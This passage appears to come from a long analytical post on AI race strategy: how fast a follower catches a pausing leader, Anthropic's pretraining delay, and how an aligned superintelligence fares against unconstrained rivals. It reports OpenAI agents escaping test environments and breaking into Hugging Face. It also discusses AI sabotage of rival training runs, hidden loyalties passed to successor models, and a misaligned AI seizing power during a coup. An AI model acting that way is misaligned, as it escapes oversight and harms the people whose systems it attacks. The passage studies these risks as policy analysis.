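Diffusion therefore fades as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. The quantity G + a/δ then decays exponentially at the rate δ. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap at the halt, and the follower draws level when it has fallen to a/δ. The ratio of these two values is 1 + u, where u = δG₀/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is therefore

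ln(1 + u) / δ.

To get u from the forecasters' figures, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. The leader's speed was then also a + δG₀, and the raw lead was G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time make this ratio 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u / (1 + u) of the follower's progress, or about 80 percent. (The 81 percent in Gan's main results comes from a fuller version in which research speeds up.)

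The table tracks such a follower after the halt. The gap is in months of progress at the leader's old speed, and the follower's speed is a fraction of that speed.

| Months since the halt | Gap | Follower's speed | Share of its progress that comes from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

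After the leader halts, the follower takes a year to catch up, closing more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months.

The result is sensitive to the raw lead and the catch-up time, which are both the forecasters' rough judgments. If China needed eight months instead of twelve to erase a six-month lead, diffusion would account for about 45 percent of its progress rather than 80 percent.

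### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader slows to a speed s instead of halting, the gap G changes at the rate s − a − δG and approaches (s − a)/δ. If s is at least a, that value is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. Otherwise the follower eventually does, unless the leader first finishes what it is building. So the leader only has to keep up with the follower's own research, and the more the follower depends on copying, the slower the leader can go. The table shows this for the forecasters' range, with the catch-up time fixed at twelve months.

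| Raw lead | u | Share of follower's progress from the leader | Slowest speed that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 6% of the old speed |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 42% |

Keeping the lead is a weak standard, though. A leader with a six-month lead that dropped to half speed would stay in front forever, but its gap would shrink to 2.2 months of progress and its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to under seven. That would leave it much less time to react if something went wrong.

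In this model, the leader also regains the lost ground. Once it returns to full speed, the follower can match its pace only by copying across a wide gap, so the gap grows back toward six months, recovering half of the loss in about five months. A pause therefore does the leader little harm unless superintelligence arrives during those months, in which case it does a great deal.

Gan's fuller model lets research speed up as AI improves and chips multiply. A lab that normally spends half its compute on making models more capable can then cut that share to about 0.86 percent and never fall behind. This result is hard to believe because it depends on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a lab that slow would have 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Parrack estimates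 that a Chinese lab has about 29 percent of the compute of a leading American lab and does research a little over half as fast.

If Parrack is right, Gan's own table of alternative cases implies that the follower would catch a halted leader in about seven months, and that the leader would have to keep roughly 14 percent of its compute on capability research to stay ahead. The year-long estimate holds only if Chinese labs get far less out of their chips than American labs do. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind its reasoning model months before OpenAI released o1, so an eighth of the American speed seems too low an estimate for Chinese research. A halted leader's lead would probably last closer to seven months than to twelve.

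The difference matters for AI Futures Project's proposal to require American companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for capabilities, and the group assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute. The total of 10 percent is plenty by Gan's figures and too little by Parrack's, if the Chinese lab puts half its compute into research.

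### Chips keep arriving during a pause

In Gan's model, both countries keep installing chips even if they agree to stop improving their models, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 over a two-year pause. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up with a leader that keeps to it.

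The time available to detect cheating therefore shrinks while the visible lead looks unchanged. Inspectors who promise to detect a secret program within a year are fast enough at first. A year later, a secret program found after ten months has already passed the leader.

Gan adds a game in which each government chooses between complying and cheating. In his example a government gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, since (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) is 0.32. That requirement is low, but meeting it requires more spending as the time available to catch cheating shortens, and after about 19 months monitoring costs each government more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months,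 and doubling it means that the agreement never starts. Gan acknowledges that nobody has evidence for these payoffs, but the direction of the result holds for others too. A long pause, such as the five years in *AI 2040*, needs inspection that gets faster every year or a limit on new chips.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next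 model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees had moved to safety work. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement at the point where each model starts building the next. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) presents the difference between Anthropic's wait and the one Amodei proposes as a sign of the pressure on a company that also has to satisfy investors.

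Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay has only a tiny effect on what AI can do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Model, all of them medians of wide ranges.

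| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use the better algorithms staff find in the meantime. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new AI model, so the delays add up to four weeks, twice the length of a single wait.

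Some readers doubted that the pause was real. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young answered that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the pause was real. Even if it did delay Anthropic by six weeks, the company would lose ground mainly to OpenAI and Google, since the other American labs kept going and the American lead over China doesn't depend on one company.

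### How a pacing rule can raise the risk

Slowing down is meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe, so a rule that shortened the lead without lowering that chance would not be worth adopting. Gan tested several rules in a scenario where the follower keeps racing. He took a very pessimistic input from AI Futures Project, a 75 percent chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in disaster, and adjusted everything else to fit it. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

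| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capabilities and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% |

The last two rules make the leader's own AI safer but the world more dangerous, because they slow the leader most at the end of takeoff, when models are strongest. The follower, which obeys neither rule, then nearly catches up while its systems are extremely capable and its safety work is half as productive. Under the rule about older models, which resembles Anthropic's waiting period but lasts longer, the leader's catch-up time drops to a low of 3.9 months.

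AI Futures Project had recommended slowing down most at the end of takeoff, because strong AIs can do so much of the safety research. In August it suggested allowing only models that were at least nine months old to work on AI research, though it thought the ideal rule was a ceiling on assessed risk. Its reasoning holds if the follower slows down too, and Gan's result shows what happens if the follower doesn't. By December the group preferred limits on research compute to risk assessments.

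Even the best results in the table depend on the assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from the other, for instance by defending against it. If both countries finish their takeoffs, a race leads to catastrophe 99 percent of the time, and the 12-month pause only lowers this to 94 percent. Time to work on safety protects the world from the leader's AI, but whether it also protects against the follower's depends on what the leader can do once it has a superintelligence.

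### The case that America can afford to slow down

Parrack argues that the American advantage comes much more from chips, where it is worth years, than from research, where the lead is a few months. A lab with three and a half times its rival's compute can match the rival's research using less than a third of that compute, and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If the lab gives up part of its lead, it can later use its extra compute to win it back.

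He also doubts that slowing down sets a leader back as much as it seems to. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company later notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This shows that accidents can cause long delays, but the evidence comes from one company in one summer, and it doesn't show that OpenAI would have avoided the accidents by moving more slowly.

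The argument from security is stronger. AI Futures Project warns that while American companies remain so easy to steal from, a sprint to superhuman AI might give China the technology almost at once. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead in superhuman AI. Gan's figures also support this argument. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's progress lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

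A slower leader also gives its follower less to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if American labs slowed down together, open models elsewhere would slow down too, and the lead might not shrink, though it calls this speculation. Gan's equation partly supports the idea. A follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader can't race ahead once the leader slows, but it can still close most of the gap.

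### Critics on both sides

Opponents of pacing see any lost month as dangerous. Leavy (2026) titled his article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Aschenbrenner had warned in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of Situational Awareness, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". That warning is as much a reason to use a lead for safety work as to guard it, since a month of lead doesn't improve safety if nobody uses it for that work.

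Amodei wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He wants the United States to maintain its controls on chip exports and try to coordinate with China on safety.

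RogerDearnaley, commenting on LessWrong, put numbers on this reasoning. Suppose things go well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds the technology and 60 percent if someone else does. The odds are then 60 percent if Anthropic stops, and about 67 percent if it continues and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. But this leaves out Anthropic's effect on everyone else. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and if that lowered everyone's odds by seven points, the advantage would be gone. Every company that trusts itself more than its competitors can make the same calculation, so all of them would continue. This is a good argument for a law that binds them all.

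Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He doesn't accept that careful operation is enough to make superintelligence safe, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Lifland objects that domestic pacing would gain too little time. It can gain "at most a year or so", as his group wrote in August, and by the estimate above perhaps seven months. He thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard for an international agreement. If China refused and kept racing, he would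 have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

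## An aligned superintelligence against rivals that accept fewer limits

Restraint would still put a leader at some disadvantage after it had built an aligned superintelligence. Suppose the leader learns some months later of a rival project whose owners are willing to lie, break laws or risk everyone's lives to win. The leader's AI is honest, obeys the law, doesn't impose itself on people without their consent, and lets humans check and correct it. The rival's AI has no such limits, so although the leader can act first, it has fewer options.

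### Outgrowing, inspecting, sabotaging or absorbing a rival

Outgrowing the rival is the gentlest option. Tom Davidson pointed out in an essay for Forethought that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. But the country would have to keep its technology from spreading, and Davidson thinks many Americans would find it offensive to shut other democracies out of trade, which would hurt everyone, including Americans. Excluding others would also set a precedent. If 100 people own equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 can do it again. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc, though a shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

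Outgrowing the rival also does not eliminate it. A project with a thousandth of the leader's wealth might still be able to make a plague.

A commenter on the Forethought essay argued that leaks and spying would fall steeply once AIs replaced the leader's human researchers, since no human would then hold the important knowledge. Human oversight would bring back part of the problem, because overseers who understand an AI well enough to catch its mistakes probably know something worth stealing.

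Another option is to inspect the world's chips and stop any project large enough to be dangerous, as the American and Chinese governments do in *AI 2040*. This is lawful with a treaty, but without one it means spying on other countries' data centers. It also gets harder every year. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms cut that number sixfold each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The same system would take about 2,800 chips in two years and 13 in five. Even if the number fell only threefold each year, it would be about 400 after five years. Gains that fast can't continue forever, and outsiders would first have to get the algorithms, but a leader that inspected only large data centers would eventually miss dangerous projects.

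Sabotage is quicker. The leader's AI could break into the rival's computers and quietly corrupt its training runs, perhaps without hurting anyone. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar list sabotage among the ways a leader could extend a temporary advantage, along with buying more chips and lobbying for restrictions on competitors. But breaking into other people's computers is usually a crime, and it normally depends on deception. A government could authorize it as a covert operation, but would risk war if the other side found out. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it never attacked the Soviet bomb project, and a democracy with a superintelligence might hesitate in the same way.

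An agreement with the rival would best fit the leader's limits. The leader could offer the rival medicines, wealth and a say in how people use the AI, in return for stopping. Negotiating would take time, though, and an unscrupulous rival might sign and carry on in secret. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that the two sides could address this by jointly designing AI systems that pursue a compromise between their goals and giving those systems the power to enforce it. Both sides would have to trust the design, and the one with the weaker AI might not be able to check it.

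### What the limits cost

If the limits make the leader slower than an otherwise equal rival by a constant fraction c of the rival's speed, a lead of L months lasts L/c months.

| Handicap | A 6-month lead lasts | A 24-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 20 years |
| 25% | 2 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 4 years |

A one-time delay, such as a two-month safety review, shortens the lead by a fixed amount, but a permanent handicap eventually erases any lead unless the leader has enough extra resources to make up for it. Parrack estimated that 3.5 times as much compute makes a lab's research about 1.9 times as fast. A lab with that advantage could work 47 percent less effectively than its rival and still keep pace.

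Some limits are a greater disadvantage when events move quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. If a human takes a day to approve each important step, a rival's AI can do that much thinking about its reply in the meantime. People could instead approve general rules in advance and let the AI act within them. That recovers most of the speed, except in situations people didn't foresee when they wrote the rules.

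### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the main argument that aligned AI could compete despite such limits. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. This influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

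The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In two-player games where an extra move never hurts, such as tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, without having to learn it from the second player. Similarly, Christiano imagines an aligned AI finding plans as good as an unaligned AI's by searching with the same methods, not by spying on it and repeating its moves.

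Christiano used the assumption to support an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. If the unaligned AI gets rich by running factories, for example, an aligned AI can run factories too and give its owners the money. If the total to be won is fixed, the AI and each group are in the same position, so each can expect 1 percent of the future and humans together can expect 99 percent.

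This supports a more modest aim than permanent dominance. Aligned AI wouldn't need to stop every later project if a project that started with 1 percent of the resources could expect to end up with about 1 percent. But the argument requires humans to use aligned AI to put the other 99 percent to work, and the first company with an aligned superintelligence would own far less than that. Christiano also worried, in the comments on his essay, that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea. So the leader would have to make its AI, or its benefits, available to people who might otherwise use something worse.

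Christiano treated the assumption as a reasonable default and listed eleven ways it could fail. He thought the most important was that people might not be able to align AI at all, but in this hypothetical case they can. Several other failures would still be possible, and a longer lead would help with some of them much more than others.

### Values that are harder to pursue

Training an AI to pursue something measurable, such as money or clicks, is easier than training it to pursue what is good for people. The leader has already done the extra work for its first superintelligence, but has to do it again for each successor. A bigger lead makes up for this extra work for a while, and more resources could do so for longer.

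Oversight is a deeper problem, which Wei Dai, debating Christiano in the comments, compared to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is gaining better positions and still be unable to stop it, except by letting another program choose every move. An AI that follows its owner's judgment about what to pursue would inherit the owner's mistakes. Christiano replied that the owner could ask for something broader, such as flexible influence to use later, and leave the planning to the AI. That works only if the AI understands what the owner would count as staying in control. A longer lead gives people more time to check the AI's understanding in calmer conditions.

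Some rivals might want growth itself. An AI that only wanted to expand through space as fast as possible would burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, while an AI that wanted to build something would keep those resources as materials. The leader could not restrain a rival that wants to burn resources by threatening to waste them or by appealing to a shared interest in saving them. How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel, because burning more fuel may add very little speed once ships are close to the speed of light. If defenders in space have the advantage, a leader that arrived first could keep what it had claimed, so a longer lead would help a great deal.

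### Threats

Christiano imagined a world in which 99 percent of people want one thing and 1 percent want another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would lose far more if anyone carried out the threat.

A longer lead can make a rival more willing to risk destroying everything. Suppose each side can either compete peacefully or take a gamble that either destroys everything or wins outright. The leader values its own victory at 100, destruction at 0, and the rival's victory at 40, because people would survive under a bad ruler. The rival cares only about winning, so it values its own victory at 100 and everything else at 0. If the leader's chance of winning peacefully is q, which rises with its lead, peace is worth 40 + 60q to the leader and 100(1 − q) to the rival. The leader will gamble only if the risk of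 destruction is below 0.6(1 − q), but the rival will gamble at any risk below q.

| Leader's chance of winning peacefully | Highest risk of destruction the leader would accept | Highest risk the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 18% | 70% |
| 90% | 6% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 99% |

The further behind the rival falls, the less it has to lose. If the leader has a 99 percent chance of winning, the rival would take a gamble that almost certainly kills everyone, itself included. The leader can prevent this by becoming strong enough that the gamble can't succeed, or by offering the rival a share worth more than its slim chance of winning. A rival that wants only total victory would refuse the offer, but most governments and companies would rather survive.

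### Fragile humans and destructive weapons

An aligned AI has to keep people alive, partly because they want to live and partly because it needs them to decide what it should do. An AI that cares only about, say, making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and humans could not make the same threat back. Christiano notes that the machines might instead be the more vulnerable side, since they depend on complicated infrastructure of their own. As a last resort, the aligned side could put some people in cold storage and revive them later. He thinks this would work but would almost certainly be unnecessary.

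A longer lead helps if the leader uses it to build defenses. However, vaccine plants and ventilation systems take longer to build than software, so a six-month lead might produce good designs but very few finished plants or systems.

Weapons that favor attackers are harder to deal with, because a defender has to succeed every time. If a defender stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is about 63 percent. Stopping 99.9 percent lowers that chance to about 10 percent, but a thousand attacks would raise it back to 63 percent. Cheaper computing can therefore cancel the gains from better defenses by letting more people attempt an attack.

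Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, concluded that powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because attackers have an advantage and people would distrust the good AIs. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The measures he thought might work were extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building human-level AI, or relying on friendly AIs that humans can't correct. Relying on such AIs would give up the oversight that made the leader's AI acceptable to many people.

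If Byrnes is right, a lead solves this problem only if the leader uses it to stop later projects before they finish. But if defenders turn out to have the advantage, protecting cities, computers and power plants well may be enough. The answer may differ between weapons, because computer flaws can be patched everywhere within days, while a new disease can spread before anyone has made a vaccine.

### Persuasion

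Some values may be easier to promote than others. Christiano, who credited Wei Dai with pressing this point, imagined that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win more converts than a subtle set of humane values. People with humane values can't copy this strategy, because it depends on the ideology's content.

An AI that does whatever a particular person wants has a second weakness, because a rival that can change the person's mind doesn't have to defeat the AI. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost everyone, but few would accept that life.

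A bigger lead doesn't make people harder to persuade. The leader's AI might get better at spotting manipulation and warning people about it, but a rival only has to be good enough to fool some of the public. An honest AI has one advantage because people are more likely to believe its warnings if it has never lied.

### What legitimacy gains

A leader that accepts limits also attracts help. The United States and its allies, for example, together have at least twice the output of the United States alone. If honesty, law and oversight made a leader 25 percent less effective, it would need a third more resources to make up the difference, and an alliance that doubled its resources would provide more than enough.

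The Forethought commenter who thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world said it would need a head start of years, or perhaps months, and that the rest of the world would have to refrain from attacking it or imposing a strong trade embargo. A leader that other countries trust is less likely to face an attack or embargo. It can also buy things, such as ASML's machines, that it would otherwise have to seize or reinvent. Other governments would have less reason to start crash programs, just as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally has helped keep many countries from building nuclear weapons.

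Trust matters for defense too. A hospital or power company is more likely to let an outside AI repair its computers if it believes the AI won't misuse the access. Most importantly, governments that trusted the leader's AI might let it inspect their data centers, and the leader could then look for dangerous projects without breaking into anything.

Legitimacy has limits, though. It takes time to build, and a leader with a six-month lead may not have that time. It works on governments and the public, but a small group working in secret doesn't care whether the leader is popular. It also depends on outsiders being able to tell that the AI is aligned. An unaligned AI would also claim to be aligned, and if outsiders can't test the claim, an honest leader and a dishonest one may look equally trustworthy.

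### Whether an order could last for millions of years

If the leader stopped every later project, it would have to keep doing so. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel describes lock-in as a singleton of advanced AI whose values don't change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as people, such an order could last for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution to maintain the order and give it the power to defend itself, and the leader in this section doesn't have that agreement.

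The argument starts from the reasons past regimes fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Other regimes fell when their leaders died, new technologies changed what people valued, or armies turned on the governments they served. On this argument, a world government run by loyal AIs would have no foreign enemies, and its officials would neither age nor rebel.

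Preserving the institution's founding aims would be the easy part, because computers can copy information without error. Even if each copy had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that most copies were wrong would be about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about one in two billion with eleven. Storing copies in many places would also protect the data against fires and earthquakes.

It is harder to keep the AIs' interpretation of those aims from changing as they learn. Whenever a difficult question arose, the institution could restart several copies of an AI in its original state, explain the situation to them in different ways, and let them vote. It could also avoid dangerous questions by halting progress in philosophy or even technology. Finnveden and his co-authors know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

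The institution would also have to watch everyone else. The paper estimated in 2022 that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so an AI watcher for each of the world's eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. The price of computing had fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and another decade at those rates would reduce the yearly cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. The paper says much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving to settle space on their own.

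To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order would have to keep its chance of collapse below about one in 1.4 million per year. The paper's estimate for natural threats to civilization is slightly higher, at one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. But the paper argues that the natural disasters most dangerous to people kill by blocking sunlight for a few years, which machines with nuclear power or stored energy could survive. An order could also grow safer with age as it learned from its mistakes. The main exception the paper gives is an alien civilization, which could be as strong as the order when they met.

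The argument is more convincing that values could be stored than that a government could avoid ever making a fatal mistake, and no one can test it on an institution that doesn't exist. In 2021, before Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman published their fuller argument, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long run. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that his earlier treatment was "pretty hand-wavy".

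A permanent arrangement, if one is possible, needn't fix every value. The three authors suggest an institution that could be changed only through a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. It could ban hostile superintelligences forever and leave the rest of politics open, but someone would still hold enormous power to enforce the ban.

### The danger of a lasting lead

Aligned AI can serve the wrong people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but an AI workforce built to obey one leader could remove that check. The leader of an AI project could also give its systems a hidden loyalty, which each generation of AI would pass to the next until the military was using them. A coup might not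 need many of these systems, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

A lasting lead makes this more dangerous. If one project is far ahead, it may become the main supplier of military AI and also the only organization able to inspect that AI for hidden loyalties. Its owners may be the only people with access to superhuman hacking and planning. The paper suggests that governments might merge their AI projects to improve security, which could give the combined project a lead of many years. A coup in the leading country could then put the rest of the world under the same rulers, who might never lose power.

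This danger remains even if the leader's intentions are good at the start. Executives change, presidents lose elections or refuse to leave office, and a company that used its lead wisely may later have a new owner. A permanent lead gives each successor the same power. An AI that refuses to help with coups would be the best protection, but people would have to decide in advance which orders it should refuse, and officials disagree about what is legal during a constitutional crisis.

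On LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out another risk. People planning a coup would have to trust their AI to carry it out, and could hardly use other people to check it. If the AI was secretly misaligned, the coup would give it an easy chance to take power for itself.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, let outsiders audit their models for hidden loyalties, and protect the models even from their own executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. These measures make it harder for the leader to keep its secrets, since each new party with access could leak them. The measures also limit how far ahead a single project can get.

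The leader could reduce the conflict by choosing carefully whom to share the AI with. Giving a legislature, the courts and a few allied governments their own access would make a coup harder without handing the system to a reckless project. The lead would belong to a group whose members could check each other, and the group could still be well ahead of everyone outside it. But the group would have more people to guard, more disagreements to settle before acting, and a greater chance that one member would go its own way.
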